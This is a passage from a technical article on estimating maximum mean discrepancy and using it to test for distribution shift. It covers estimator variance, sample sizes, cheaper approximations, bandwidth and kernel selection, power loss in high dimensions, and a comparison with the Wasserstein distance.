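For samples of equal size, Gretton and colleagues also give a slightly simpler unbiased estimate. It matches the inputs in pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) and also leaves out the similarity between the two inputs in each pair, so its value depends on the order of the data. For the six points, it is −0.262 with the pairs (0, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 6), and exactly 0 with the pairs (0, 6), (1, 1) and (2, 2). With 500 inputs in each sample, its difference from MMD²_u is negligible.

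### Scatter with and without a shift

MMD²_u scatters much less when P and Q are equal than when they differ. The reason lies in the witness function, w(t) = μ_P(t) − μ_Q(t). The error of the estimate splits into terms that depend on one input at a time and terms that depend on pairs:

MMD²_u − MMD² = (2/m) Σ (w(xᵢ) − E w(X)) − (2/n) Σ (w(yⱼ) − E w(Y)) + pair terms

The first two sums are averages of independent quantities, so by the central limit theorem they are approximately normal, and for m = n they shrink like 1/√n. The pair terms shrink like 1/n, so they hardly matter in large samples when there is a shift. But if P = Q, w is zero everywhere, so the first two sums vanish and only the pair terms remain.

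To find the distribution of the pair terms, treat the bump k(x, ·) of each input as a vector. Choose perpendicular axes along which the bumps from P are uncorrelated, and let λ₁, λ₂, … be their variances along these axes. On axis l, the difference between the two sample averages is approximately normal with variance λ_l(1/m + 1/n). MMD²_b is the squared length of the whole difference, so it is a weighted sum of squared standard normal variables Z_l². Each of these is a chi-squared variable with mean 1. Leaving out the self-pairs subtracts the means:

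MMD²_u ≈ (1/m + 1/n) Σ λ_l (Z_l² − 1)

This distribution is lopsided, with many small negative values and a longer tail of positive ones. If all the variance lay along a single axis, the estimate would be negative 68% of the time. A threshold that assumes a normal distribution would therefore be wrong. Operators usually set the threshold by reshuffling the data.

In the test case, the standard deviation of MMD²_u is 0.00057 without a shift and about 0.0017 with the shift of 0.4. The shift raises the average by 0.0049, so the two cases are still easy to tell apart.

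Simulations by Zhong, Fu and Yang (2026), in *Unified Unbiased Variance Estimation for MMD*, show both regimes. They drew samples from Laplace distributions and raised the sample size from 126 to 15,849, a factor of about 126. With a Gaussian kernel and no shift, the estimated variance fell by a factor of about 15,850, close to the square of 126. When the two distributions were 1 apart, it fell by a factor of 143.

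When the MMD is positive, the slower regime, 1/√n, applies unless the witness function is constant over all inputs that P can produce and also constant over all inputs that Q can produce. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (Wei, Jalali and Sutherland, December 2025) corrects several papers that stated the regime always applies, including two co-authored by Sutherland.

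For example, suppose one die shows only 1, 2 and 3, another shows only 4, 5 and 6, and each die shows its three faces equally often. With a kernel that is 1 when two faces match and 0 otherwise, w is 1/3 on every face of the first die and −1/3 on every face of the second. The terms w(xᵢ) and w(yⱼ) are therefore constant, so the standard deviation of the estimate is only of order 1/n, even though MMD² is 2/3.

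Wei and colleagues prove that this cannot happen with a continuous, bounded kernel if the ranges of P and Q overlap. With a Gaussian kernel, it also cannot happen if both distributions spread over regions of positive volume. Most monitors of continuous features meet one of these conditions. The exception is harmless when it occurs, because a clear difference with unusually little noise is easy to detect.

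### A long reference sample and a short window

Reference samples are usually larger than windows, so the case m = n is the exception in monitoring. The variance without a shift has a simple formula for any m and n. It uses the centred kernel

k̃(x, x′) = k(x, x′) − E k(x, X′) − E k(X, x′) + E k(X, X′)

When P = Q, replacing k with k̃ does not change MMD²_u, because the subtracted terms cancel across the three averages. Averaging k̃ over one input with the other fixed gives zero, so the values of k̃ for any two different pairs of inputs are uncorrelated. The variance of each average is therefore E k̃² divided by the number of distinct pairs.

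The reference sample has m(m − 1)/2 distinct pairs, the window has n(n − 1)/2, and there are mn pairs between them. The last average enters the formula with a factor of 2, which multiplies its variance by 4. Hence

Var(MMD²_u) = E k̃² × (2/(m(m − 1)) + 2/(n(n − 1)) + 4/(mn))

The expression in brackets is about 8/n² when m = n, and 2/n² when m is unlimited. Storing more reference data can therefore cut the variance to a quarter at best, which halves the standard deviation. In the test case, E k̃² is 0.0101, and the formula gives these values:

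| Reference inputs | Window inputs | Standard deviation of MMD²_u without a shift |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 0.00057 |
| 1,200 | 500 | 0.00040 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 0.00030 |
| unlimited | 500 | 0.00029 |
| 1,200 | 1,000 | 0.00026 |

With 1,200 reference inputs, doubling the window reduces the scatter more than an unlimited reference sample would, but it also slows the response.

A monitor also compares every window with the same reference sample, so part of the error repeats from week to week. This part comes from the first term in the brackets. It has a standard deviation of 0.00012 with 1,200 reference inputs, and averaging over many windows does not reduce it.

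When there is a shift, a large reference sample helps less. The variance is then mainly (4/m) Var w(X) + (4/n) Var w(Y), and increasing m without limit removes only the first term. In the test case with the shift, the standard deviation falls from 0.0017 to 0.0011. Wei and colleagues' claim that surplus data can reduce the variance by a factor of up to two is about right with a shift, but their own limiting distribution implies a factor of four without one.

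The limiting distribution that Gretton and colleagues derived in 2012 assumes that m and n grow in proportion. Wei and colleagues scale the estimate by the smaller sample size, which extends the result to cases where one sample outgrows the other, such as when n grows like m². They also use this extended result to train kernels for unequal samples. Earlier methods for choosing a kernel assumed equal sizes, so users often discarded data to make the sizes match.

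The experiment compared CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs, with CIFAR-10.1, a later set of 2,031 photographs collected to resemble it. One procedure trained a neural-network kernel on balanced batches and tested samples of equal size. The other kept the true ratio between the two sample sizes in both training and testing. Both had the same training data, with 1,000 images from CIFAR-10.1 and up to 8,000 from CIFAR-10. With 1,000 from each, the first procedure detected the difference between the datasets in 61% of tests and the second in 67%, a gap within the margin of error. With 8,000 from CIFAR-10, the figures were 82% and 99.9%. The second procedure had both a kernel trained for unequal samples and more test data, and the experiment does not show how much each contributed to its higher detection rate.

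### Estimating the variance from data

An operator who wants an error bar for MMD²_u has to estimate its variance from the same samples. When the two samples are the same size, *Unbiased estimators for the variance of MMD estimators* (Sutherland, 2019) gives an unbiased estimate that takes about as long to compute as MMD²_u. In January 2026, Zhong and colleagues gave a formula for any sample sizes m and n. It adds the variance of the pair terms to that of the single-input terms, so it covers both regimes.

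When the distributions differ, the methods give similar estimates of the variance. In Zhong and colleagues' simulations with a shift of 1, a Gaussian kernel and 126 inputs per sample, Sutherland's estimate was 0.00190, Zhong and colleagues' estimate was 0.00194, and the large-sample formula from Wei and colleagues gave 0.00189.

Without a shift, the methods can overestimate the contribution of the single-input terms. The true witness function is zero, but the one computed from two samples never is, and its apparent variation can be larger than the variance of the pair terms. Sutherland's method corrects for this on average but can overshoot. With 15,849 inputs and a Gaussian kernel, it gave a negative variance estimate. This has the same cause as a negative MMD²_u, since an unbiased estimate of a quantity very close to zero will sometimes be negative, though Zhong and colleagues describe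 it as numerical instability.

Their own total is never that far off in this direction, but it is too large. With 126 inputs it was 6.8 times the classical no-shift estimate, and with 631 it was 3.1 times. The two nearly agreed only at 15,849 inputs. They acknowledge that their total is systematically larger, which is hard to reconcile with calling it unbiased. The pair terms alone came within 7% of the classical estimate at every sample size. An operator should therefore use only the pair terms to judge how large MMD²_u can get by chance, and the full variance for a confidence interval around a shift that has clearly occurred.

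### A guaranteed error bound

The limiting distributions hold for large samples. Gretton and colleagues also prove a bound that holds for samples of any size. If the kernel's values lie between 0 and K, then

|MMD_b − MMD| ≤ 2(√(K/m) + √(K/n)) + ε

with probability at least 1 − 2 exp(−ε²mn/(2K(m + n))). Here MMD_b is the square root of the plug-in estimate, so the bound concerns the MMD and not its square. A separate theorem covers the square. For samples of equal size m, it states that MMD²_u exceeds MMD² by more than t with probability at most exp(−t²⌊m/2⌋/(8K²)), where ⌊m/2⌋ is m/2 rounded down.

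Neither bound depends on the number of dimensions, but both are very loose. With a Gaussian kernel, 1,200 reference inputs and a window of 500, the first guarantees with 95% probability that the MMD estimate is within 0.29 of the truth, but the shift of 0.4 in the test case has an MMD of only 0.070. With 500 inputs in each sample, the second guarantees with 95% probability that MMD²_u is at most 0.31 too high, but the standard deviation of MMD²_u in the test case is below 0.002. The bounds are loose because they must hold for every pair of distributions and every kernel with the same maximum. They prove that the error shrinks like 1/√m + 1/√n, but they are of little use as alarm thresholds for windows of this size.

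### No estimator has a better rate

*Minimax Lower Bounds of Kernel Discrepancy Estimation* (Cribeiro-Ramallo, Kalinke and Szabó, July 2026) proved that no estimator of the MMD can improve on the rate m^(−1/2) + n^(−1/2) in the worst case. Earlier results covered only numerical data and particular families of kernels. *Minimax Estimation of Kernel Mean Embeddings* (Tolstikhin, Sriperumbudur and Muandet, 2016) had shown that no method can estimate a mean embedding faster than n^(−1/2) when the kernel depends only on the difference between two inputs, and that smoother kernels and densities do not improve this rate. The new theorem also covers unbounded kernels and data such as text strings and graphs. It requires a characteristic kernel and excludes trivial cases in which no distribution on the space has any variation.

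The proof sets up two situations that no method can reliably tell apart:

1. In the first, both samples come from the same distribution P₀, so the MMD is zero.
2. In the second, P gives slightly more probability than P₀ to some inputs and slightly less to others, by relative amounts proportional to m^(−1/2). Q differs from P₀ in the opposite direction, by amounts proportional to n^(−1/2).

These changes are so small that the KL divergence between the distributions of the full dataset in the two situations stays below a fixed limit, however large m and n become. But the MMD in the second situation is a constant times (m^(−1/2) + n^(−1/2)). An estimator that is close to the true MMD in one situation must therefore often be wrong in the other, by at least half the difference between the two MMDs.

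This is consistent with the faster 1/n rate for MMD²_u when P = Q, because when the squared MMD is near zero, an error of 1/n in it corresponds to an error of 1/√n in the MMD.

To halve the worst-case error in 10 dimensions, an operator needs 4 times as much data for the MMD and about 1,000 times as much for W1. But a given shift can have a smaller MMD in more dimensions, so a test may still miss it even though the MMD's error falls faster with more data.

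### Cheaper estimates

A modern computer can easily calculate the full estimate with 1,200 reference cases and a window of 500. With 100,000 inputs in each sample, the estimate needs 20 billion kernel values, so an approximation becomes attractive.

The linear-time estimate of Gretton and colleagues uses each input only once. It takes two inputs from each sample, computes

k(x₁, x₂) + k(y₁, y₂) − k(x₁, y₂) − k(x₂, y₁)

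and moves on to the next two. The final estimate is the average of the n/2 results. Without a shift, each result has variance 4 E k̃², so the average has variance 8 E k̃²/n, about n times that of the full estimate. In the test case, the linear-time estimate would need about 250,000 inputs per sample to scatter as little as the full estimate does with 500. Its advantages are that it needs almost no memory, so it can run on a stream of data, and that it is approximately normal even without a shift, which makes a threshold easy to calculate.

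A block estimate divides each sample into blocks of B inputs, computes the full MMD²_u for each pair of blocks, and averages the results. Its variance without a shift is about 8 E k̃²/(nB), and its computing time grows in proportion to nB. Doubling B therefore roughly halves this variance and doubles the computing time.

Random Fourier features approximate the kernel instead of leaving out pairs. The Gaussian kernel is an average of cosines:

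k(x, y) = E cos(ω·(x − y))

where each coordinate of the random frequency ω is normal with mean zero and standard deviation 1/σ. The operator draws D frequencies, computes the averages of cos(ω·x) and sin(ω·x) over each sample, and adds up the squared differences between the two samples. Dividing by D gives an approximation to MMD²_b, and removing the self-pairs turns it into an approximation to MMD²_u. The computing time grows with (m + n)D.

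Choosing D frequencies at random adds some variance. In the test case without a shift, E k̃² in the variance formula becomes 0.0101 + 0.125/D on average, so 100 frequencies add about 12% to the variance. With the shift of 0.4, the choice of frequencies also changes the measured MMD² by about 13% for D = 100 and 4% for D = 1,000.

For the test case with 500 inputs in each sample and no shift, the methods compare as follows:

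| Estimate | Standard deviation | Values to compute |
|---|---|---|
| Full MMD²_u | 0.00057 | 500,000 kernel values |
| 100 random frequencies | 0.00060 | 100,000 products ω·x |
| Blocks of 25 | 0.0026 | 25,000 kernel values |
| Linear-time | 0.013 | 1,000 kernel values |

The shift adds 0.0049 to MMD², which is more than eight standard deviations for the first two methods, about two for the block estimate and less than half of one for the linear-time estimate.

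Although the Gaussian kernel is characteristic, an average over finitely many cosines is not, so some pairs of different distributions agree at all D random frequencies. A monitor that keeps the same frequencies would never detect a shift from one to the other, and the variance does not reflect this weakness. Drawing new frequencies for each window prevents the same shifts from being missed every time, but makes readings from different weeks less comparable.

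If the operator monitors a single number, such as average brightness, no approximation is necessary. With the Laplace kernel, exp(−|x − y|/σ), sorting the inputs makes it possible to compute MMD²_u exactly in time proportional to n log n. Let Rᵢ be the total similarity between the i-th smallest input and all smaller ones. Then

Rᵢ = (Rᵢ₋₁ + 1) exp(−(xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁)/σ)

so a single pass through the sorted data gives the sum over all pairs. Running the same pass on the two samples merged together, and subtracting the sums for each sample alone, gives the similarities between them.

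Zhong and colleagues extend this known method to the variance and process a million inputs within seconds. Their fast and direct calculations agree on MMD²_u to every printed digit, but not on the variance of the pair terms. With n = 100 the fast result is 12% below the direct one, and with n = 10 the fast result is negative and the direct one positive. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to rounding, but rounding errors in sums over so few numbers are far too small to explain it. The printed method also treats the sum of the squared kernel values as equal to the sum of the squared row totals, which is false in general. Until someone corrects the variance formula, it is safer to use the fast method only for MMD²_u.

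## Why maximum mean discrepancy still loses power in high dimensions

The error of the MMD estimate shrinks like 1/√n in any number of dimensions, while the error of the Wasserstein estimate shrinks like n^(−1/d). It is tempting to conclude that a test for shift based on the MMD works as well in 1,000 dimensions as in 10. The argument goes like this:

1. The sampling error of the MMD does not grow with the number of dimensions.
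2. If an operator can estimate a distance accurately, the operator can tell whether it is zero.
3. An MMD test therefore detects a given shift equally well in any number of dimensions.

The error in estimating maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) from samples does not grow with dimension, but a test based on MMD keeps its power only if the distance stays large compared with that error. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014) showed in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* that the population MMD shrinks as dimensions are added, so the test loses power.

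They suggest that people take the second premise from a familiar problem in which testing is easier than estimation. With 500 draws from a standard Gaussian in 100 dimensions, the sample mean is typically about 0.45 away from the true mean, yet a test usually notices if the true mean is only 0.3 away from zero. With the MMD, estimation is easier than testing, partly because the true MMD is always close to zero in high dimensions.

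### The population distance shrinks

Suppose that P is a standard Gaussian in d dimensions and Q is the same distribution with its mean moved by δ. For the Gaussian kernel with bandwidth σ, Reddi and colleagues' closed form is

MMD² = 2(1 + 2/σ²)^(−d/2) × (1 − exp(−‖δ‖²/(2σ² + 4)))

The factor (1 + 2/σ²)^(−d/2) is the average similarity of two inputs from P. The last factor is the proportion by which the shift lowers this average when one of the two inputs comes from Q instead.

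The usual way to choose σ is the median heuristic, which sets it from the median distance between pairs of inputs. Garreau, Jitkrittum and Kanagawa (2017), in *Large sample analysis of the median heuristic*, point out that definitions differ: some authors use the median distance itself and others divide it by √2. In this example the squared distance between two inputs averages 2d, so the second definition gives σ ≈ √d. For small shifts the closed form then becomes

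MMD² ≈ ‖δ‖²/((d + 2)e)

where e is 2.718. If the mean moves by 1, this is 0.031 in 10 dimensions, 0.0036 in 100, and 0.0005 in 768, a common size for the representations that neural networks produce. The first definition changes the constants but leaves the decline at 1/d.

In 768 dimensions, the true MMD² is only 0.0005, but with 500 inputs in each sample, the dimension-free guarantee from the previous section allows the estimate to be 0.31 too high.

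### The sampling noise shrinks too

It would be just as wrong to conclude that the test becomes useless. With 500 inputs per sample, MMD²_u has a standard deviation of 0.00064 in 10 dimensions when there is no shift. If the noise stayed at that level, a shift with an MMD² of 0.0005 would be smaller than the noise. But the variance formula from the previous section gives much less noise in 768 dimensions:

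| Dimensions | MMD² for a shift of 1 | Standard deviation without a shift | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.033 | 0.00064 | 51 |
| 100 | 0.0036 | 0.00021 | 17 |
| 768 | 0.00048 | 0.000075 | 6.4 |

(The first MMD² is slightly higher than 0.031 because the table uses the exact formula.)

In high dimensions nearly all pairs of inputs are about the same distance apart, so their kernel values are nearly equal and the averages of those values vary little. As the dimension d grows, the MMD² falls like 1/d and the noise in its estimate falls like 1/√d, so the ratio of MMD² to noise falls like 1/√d. Reddi and colleagues attribute the loss of power to the population MMD² approaching zero, but this is only half of the explanation. The other half is that it approaches zero faster than the noise does.

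### How many inputs a test needs

Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues (2015), in *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs*, derived the test's power when only the mean changes, by a vector δ. If the bandwidth σ is large compared with the distances between inputs, the Gaussian kernel is approximately 1 − ‖x − y‖²/(2σ²). When this is averaged over the samples, the terms that involve only one input cancel, so MMD²_u is approximately an estimate of ‖δ‖²/σ². At such bandwidths, changing σ scales the signal and the noise equally, so it has no effect on power.

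Without a shift, this estimate of ‖δ‖² has a standard deviation of √(8d)/n. A shift adds 8‖δ‖²/n to the variance. If z is the number of standard deviations at which the operator sets the alarm, then

power ≈ Φ((n‖δ‖² − z√(8d)) / √(8d + 8n‖δ‖²))

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. A false alarm rate of 5% corresponds to z = 1.645.

In 100 dimensions, √(8d) is 28.3, so the alarm goes off when n times the estimate exceeds 46.5. If n‖δ‖² is 78.3, the expression in brackets is (78.3 − 46.5)/√(800 + 626), or 0.84, and the power is 80%. Detecting a shift of 1 with this power therefore requires 79 inputs in each sample. The same calculation gives 30 inputs in 10 dimensions and 204 in 768 dimensions. The normal approximation slightly underestimates the number needed in 10 dimensions, where an exact calculation gives 33.

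Since n and ‖δ‖² enter the formula only as a product, halving the shift always quadruples the number of inputs required. When the shift is small, that number grows like √d. With the shift of 0.4 from the earlier sections and 500 inputs per sample, the power is 99% in 10 dimensions, 81% in 100 and 28% in 768.

Ramdas and colleagues prove the formula for bandwidths that grow faster than the median heuristic's. They only conjecture it for the median heuristic itself, but their simulations and the ratios in the table above agree with it.

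Real features usually differ in variance, so the sum of the squared variances along uncorrelated directions replaces d in the noise term. If 10 directions have variance 1 and the other 758 have variance 0.01, the sum is 10.08, and the test is about as noisy as in 10 dimensions. But a shift along a low-variance direction is hard to detect against the noise from the high-variance ones. If the mean moves by 0.1 in a direction with a standard deviation of 0.1, a test with 500 inputs per sample detects the shift only slightly more than 10% of the time. A test of that direction alone would need only 13 inputs.

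### Fair alternatives

The calculations so far kept the length of δ fixed as dimensions were added. One could just as well move every coordinate, and the conclusion would be the opposite. The table shows the number of inputs per sample needed for 80% power:

| Dimensions | One coordinate moves by 1 | Every coordinate moves by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 298 |
| 100 | 79 | 79 |
| 768 | 204 | 27 |

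In the last column, each new dimension adds evidence of the shift. Reddi and colleagues found both designs in the literature, with no justification for either. In *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, Gretton and colleagues moved every coordinate and found that power hardly depended on the dimension. In another paper from the same year, Gretton and other co-authors moved one coordinate, and power fell quickly as the dimension grew.

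Reddi and colleagues call a sequence of shifts fair if the KL divergence between P and Q stays constant as the dimension d grows. The KL divergence limits how well any test can tell two distributions apart, so holding it constant makes the problem neither easier nor harder in principle. For Gaussians with unit variances whose means differ by δ, the divergence is ‖δ‖²/2. Shifting the mean of one coordinate by 1 keeps it at 0.5 in any dimension, while shifting every coordinate's mean by 0.1 raises it from 0.05 in 10 dimensions to 3.84 in 768.

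An operator who knew the direction of the shift could project all inputs onto it and compare the two samples' averages. For a shift of 1, this takes 13 inputs per sample in any number of dimensions. The rise from 30 to 204 inputs in the first column therefore comes from not knowing the direction.

A fair alternative is a benchmark for comparing methods, and real shifts in a hospital may not resemble it. A new scanner that brightens whole images changes many pixels at once, so a higher-resolution image may well contain more evidence of the change. But if an operator adds 700 features that the scanner does not affect, the shift stays the same while the noise grows, as it does under a fair alternative.

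### Choosing the bandwidth

When the mean shifts, a bandwidth that is too small reduces power far more than one that is too large. If σ stays at 1 as dimensions are added, the average similarity of two inputs from P is 3^(−d/2). For a shift of 1, MMD² falls from 0.0013 in 10 dimensions to 0.00000002 in 30. The noise also falls exponentially, but more slowly. With 500 inputs per sample, MMD² is 13 times the standard deviation of the noise in 10 dimensions and 0.7 times in 30. Setting σ by the median heuristic would raise the ratio in 30 dimensions to 31.

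The best bandwidth also depends on the kind of shift. Consider standard Gaussian data in 100 dimensions with 500 inputs per sample. In one case the mean moves by 1, and in the other the variance of a single coordinate rises from 1 to 4, a change that Reddi and colleagues also studied. The table gives MMD² divided by its no-shift standard deviation:

| Bandwidth σ | Mean moves by 1 | One variance rises to 4 |
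|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 15.5 | 3.0 |
| 10 (median heuristic) | 17.5 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 17.7 | 0.01 |

For the change in variance, the median heuristic gives a bandwidth about twice as large as it should be. In one dimension, Garreau and colleagues also found that the heuristic chose too large a bandwidth when the variance changed, but when the mean changed substantially, it chose almost the same bandwidth as a method that maximised power. Even with the larger bandwidth, the p-value for small changes in variance fell nearly as fast as with the best one.

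The last row qualifies Ramdas and colleagues' description of the MMD as a free lunch. They call it that because it detects a change in the mean as well as a specialised test does and can also detect every other kind of change. But a kernel with a very large bandwidth hardly responds to anything except the mean, so the MMD offers both advantages only when the bandwidth is near the median heuristic. Even then, a change in one variance is hard to detect.

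Choosing the bandwidth that makes the MMD largest is a mistake. In the first column of the table, MMD² is 36 times as large at σ = 10 as at σ = 100, but the test is no more powerful. For the change in variance, MMD² is larger at σ = 10 than at σ = 5, but the test is less powerful.

Reddi and colleagues also report a case where the median heuristic fails. For Laplace distributions and a Laplace kernel, the best bandwidth grew like d, but the heuristic gave one that grew like √d, which made the MMD exponentially small. Their proof uses a kernel based on the sum of absolute differences between coordinates, which grows like d, but they took the median of Euclidean distances. The median of the kernel's own distance would have given a bandwidth of the right order of magnitude.

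The heuristic also preserves the false alarm rate of a permutation test. Biggs, Schrab and Gretton (2023), in *MMD-FUSE*, point out that the median over the pooled samples does not depend on which inputs belong to which sample. Reshuffling the inputs therefore leaves the bandwidth unchanged. A representation that a neural network learns from the pooled inputs, without labels showing which sample each came from, preserves the false alarm rate for the same reason. A bandwidth computed from the reference sample alone loses this guarantee unless the operator leaves the inputs used to compute it out of the test.

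### Learning a kernel from data

One can train a kernel to maximise the power of the test instead of relying on a rule of thumb. The usual objective is the estimated MMD² divided by its estimated standard deviation. The kernel can contain a neural network, so that it compares learned features instead of raw inputs.

The operator cannot train the kernel and run the test on the same inputs. *Meta Two-Sample Testing* (2021) explains that the kernel would then fit chance differences between the two samples, and the test would raise far too many false alarms. The usual remedy is to train on one part of the data and test on the rest. The training part must be large enough to find a good kernel, but inputs used for training can't be used in the test.

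In the example with a shift of 0.4 in 100 dimensions, a test with a Gaussian kernel and 500 inputs per sample has a power of about 80%. Using half of the data to train the kernel lowers the power to about 40% if the kernel does not improve. If training found the direction of the shift exactly, a test on the remaining 250 inputs per sample would detect the shift more than 99% of the time.

The direction is hard to estimate, though. The obvious estimate is the difference between the two sample means in the training half. Noise dominates that difference, so its cosine with the true direction is only about 0.41. Projecting the test half onto this estimate gives a power of about 57%, which is more than splitting without learning a direction but less than not splitting.

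No other method would do much better here. Ramdas and colleagues prove that for Gaussians with equal variances in all directions, their formula gives the highest worst-case power that any test can achieve over all directions of the shift. If the shift could point anywhere, the only useful information about it is the length of the difference between the sample means, and a Gaussian kernel with a large bandwidth already uses that. A learned kernel can help only if the shift has some structure that training can find more easily than a direction in 100 dimensions.

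*Asymptotically Optimal One- and Two-Sample Testing with Kernels* (2019) compares using 25% and 50% of the data for training, but does not settle which share is best or when to split the data at all. It also finds that the choice of kernel matters less as the sample size grows, because any reasonable kernel then almost always detects a fixed shift.

Kübler, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Kernel Tests Without Data Splitting*, avoid splitting the data by adjusting the test to account for choosing the kernel on the same data. Their adjustment requires a statistic that is normally distributed when there is no shift, and *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023) notes that this restricts it to the linear-time estimate. That estimate varies far more than the full one, which fits Biggs and colleagues' description of the test as weak in practice.

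### Combining several bandwidths

Another way to avoid the split is to try several kernels on all the data and correct for having tried them. MMDAgg, a test by Schrab, Kim and colleagues (2023), does this by computing the MMD at several bandwidths and reporting a shift if any value exceeds the threshold for its bandwidth.

Ten independent tests, each with a false alarm rate of 5%, would raise at least one false alarm 40% of the time. The simplest correction gives each test a rate of 0.5%. In the example above, this would reduce the power of a single well-chosen kernel from about 80% to about 50%. MMDAgg usually loses less power, because kernels with similar bandwidths tend to raise false alarms together. It uses a second round of reshuffling to find the loosest thresholds that keep the overall false alarm rate at 5%.

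MMD-FUSE, the test by Biggs and colleagues, merges the kernels into one number first. For r kernels it computes

(1/t) log((1/r) Σ exp(t · MMD²_u/N))

where N is a scale factor calculated separately for each kernel from the pooled data, so that kernels with large values do not dominate. This is a soft maximum, which lies at most log(r)/t below the largest of the r scaled values. Since there is only one statistic, one round of reshuffling gives the threshold. Trying more kernels still has a price, because the largest of many noisy values tends to be larger, but the reshuffling accounts for it automatically.

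Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *DUAL*, combine aggregation with training. They noticed that adding a strong kernel can help less than adding a slightly weaker one that responds to different features, because two similar kernels provide mostly the same evidence. A very different but weak kernel helped least. Their method trains a set of kernels on half of the data, with an objective that discounts kernels whose estimates are correlated. In the test half, it keeps only the components of the combined statistic that have the same sign as in the training half. Without a shift, it keeps about half of them by chance, which roughly halves the threshold, but it nearly always keeps components that respond to a real shift.

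They compared the three tests on a standard artificial dataset called BLOB, which consists of a grid of clusters in two dimensions. P and Q have the same cluster centres but differ in the shape of the clusters. This is difficult for the median heuristic, because the median distance reflects the gaps between clusters and the change is inside them. The tests had the following power:

| Inputs per sample in each half | DUAL | MMDAgg | MMD-FUSE |
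|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.4% | 12.4% | 15.3% |
| 100 | 45.4% | 27.0% | 34.6% |
| 200 | 91.5% | 76.4% | 86.3% |
| 300 | 99.8% | 98.7% | 99.8% |

MMDAgg and MMD-FUSE need no training, so they used both halves of the data for testing, and all three methods had the same total amount of data. With 50 inputs in each half, the trained method did no better than the other two. It did better with 100, but by 300 the three methods hardly differed.

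The starting bandwidths affected power as much as the choice of method. For the results above, the tests started from bandwidths between the 5% and 95% quantiles of the distances between inputs. With random starting values and 100 inputs, power fell to 36.5% for DUAL, 14.8% for MMDAgg and 9.8% for MMD-FUSE.

BLOB has only two dimensions, so these figures are evidence about shifts on an unusual scale, not about high dimensions. Zhou and colleagues also report the highest power for DUAL on handwritten digits and ImageNet photographs, using kernels that include neural networks. Schrab and colleagues found that MMDAgg came close to tests based on neural networks on real images. According to *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (2026), the power of kernel tests depends strongly on how the data are represented as well as on the kernel, so an operator who adopts one of these tests still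 has to choose that representation.

### What no kernel can recover

A change in the mean is one of the easier shifts to detect in high dimensions. For shifts of arbitrary shape, statisticians usually assume that the difference between the densities of P and Q is smooth and ask how large it must be for a test to detect it. They measure its size by the L2 distance, the square root of the integral of the squared difference. If the difference has s derivatives, the smallest detectable distance is of order

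n^(−2s/(4s + d))

*Dimension-agnostic inference using cross U-statistics* (2020) shows that a test based on the Gaussian-kernel MMD achieves this rate and that no test can improve on it. *Regularization vs. Convolution in Kernel-Based Hypothesis Testing* (2026) obtains the corresponding rate for the squared distance, with a bandwidth that shrinks like n^(−2/(4s + d)) as the sample grows. The right bandwidth depends on s, which the operator does not know, so MMDAgg tries many bandwidths. Schrab and colleagues prove that this worsens the rate by only a very slowly growing factor.

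The exponent again depends on the dimension d. With s = 2, halving the smallest detectable difference takes about 23 times as much data in 10 dimensions and 130 million times as much in 100. Halving the smallest detectable change in the mean takes 4 times as much in either case. The MMD avoids the worst of the curse of dimensionality only for shifts that are simple on a large scale.

### The same shift measured with both distances

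A fair comparison with the Wasserstein distance requires each test's threshold to account for its no-shift baseline. The example again uses a shift of 0.4, with 500 standard Gaussian inputs in each sample.

A shift in the mean changes only the part of the squared W2 that comes from the distance between the sample means. Without a shift, that part has a standard deviation of √(8d)/n, or 0.018 in 10 dimensions, so a rise of 0.16 would be easy to see in that part alone. But the squared W2 also includes the part that remains after centring both samples. With Gaussian data, this second part varies independently of the first, so it adds noise but no information about the mean.

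Chance variation in the scale of the data sets a lower limit on this noise. If all centred inputs are 1% further from zero, their squared W2 is 2% larger. The average squared length of the centred inputs varies by chance with a relative standard deviation of √(2/(d(m + n − 2))), or 1.4% in 10 dimensions. If the squared W2 averages 5 without a shift, this variation alone gives it a standard deviation of 0.07. The rise of 0.16 is then at most 2.2 standard deviations, compared with almost 9 for the MMD. If the scatter is roughly normal, the W2 test detects the shift at most about two-thirds of the time, while the MMD test detects it 99% of the time.

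In 100 dimensions, the gap between the two tests is wider. Nearly every reference input is at a distance of more than 10 from the nearest input in the window, so the squared W2 averages at least 99, and the variation in scale makes it vary by at least 0.44. The W2 test detects the shift at most about 10% of the time, while the MMD test detects it about 80% of the time.

The Wasserstein distance still has the advantage that the population W2 is 0.4 in both cases, in the units of the data, whereas MMD² with the median heuristic drops from 0.0053 to 0.0006. An operator who switches from a 10-feature representation to a 100-feature one therefore cannot compare the old MMD readings with the new ones.

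A shift in the mean also suits the MMD particularly well. Wang, Gao and Xie (2021), in *Two-Sample Test with Kernel Projected Wasserstein Distance*, raised the variance of three coordinates from 1 to 4 and left the others unchanged. As they added dimensions, the power of an MMD test with an optimised bandwidth fell quickly. A Wasserstein test that first searched for the three-dimensional projection that best separated the samples kept much more of its power, though it had the advantage of a projection with exactly as many dimensions as had changed.

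On real images, by contrast, the MMD test detected a change more often than the projected Wasserstein test. Wang and colleagues drew two samples from the MNIST digits and replaced 15% of one with images of the digit 1. With 400 images per sample for training and another 400 for testing, the MMD test detected the change 95.6% of the time and the projected Wasserstein test 59.1%. A version of the Wasserstein test with a nonlinear projection built from a kernel reached 97.8%.

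## Choosing what to measure: raw inputs, learned representations or model outputs

The Wasserstein distance and the MMD are computed from vectors of numbers, so an operator first has to choose which numbers represent each input. For a mammogram, they could be a million pixel values, a few settings from the file header, several hundred values from a hidden layer of the neural network that processes the image, or the network's output, a single probability of cancer. The same scanner change can produce a large distance in one of these representations and none in another.

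### Maps that hide a shift

Let f be a fixed map from inputs to representations, and let f(P) be the distribution of f(X) when X is drawn from P. If P and Q are equal, then f(P) and f(Q) are equal too, so any difference between f(P) and f(Q) means that P and Q differ. But f can map different inputs to the same representation, so f(P) and f(Q) may be equal even when P and Q differ.

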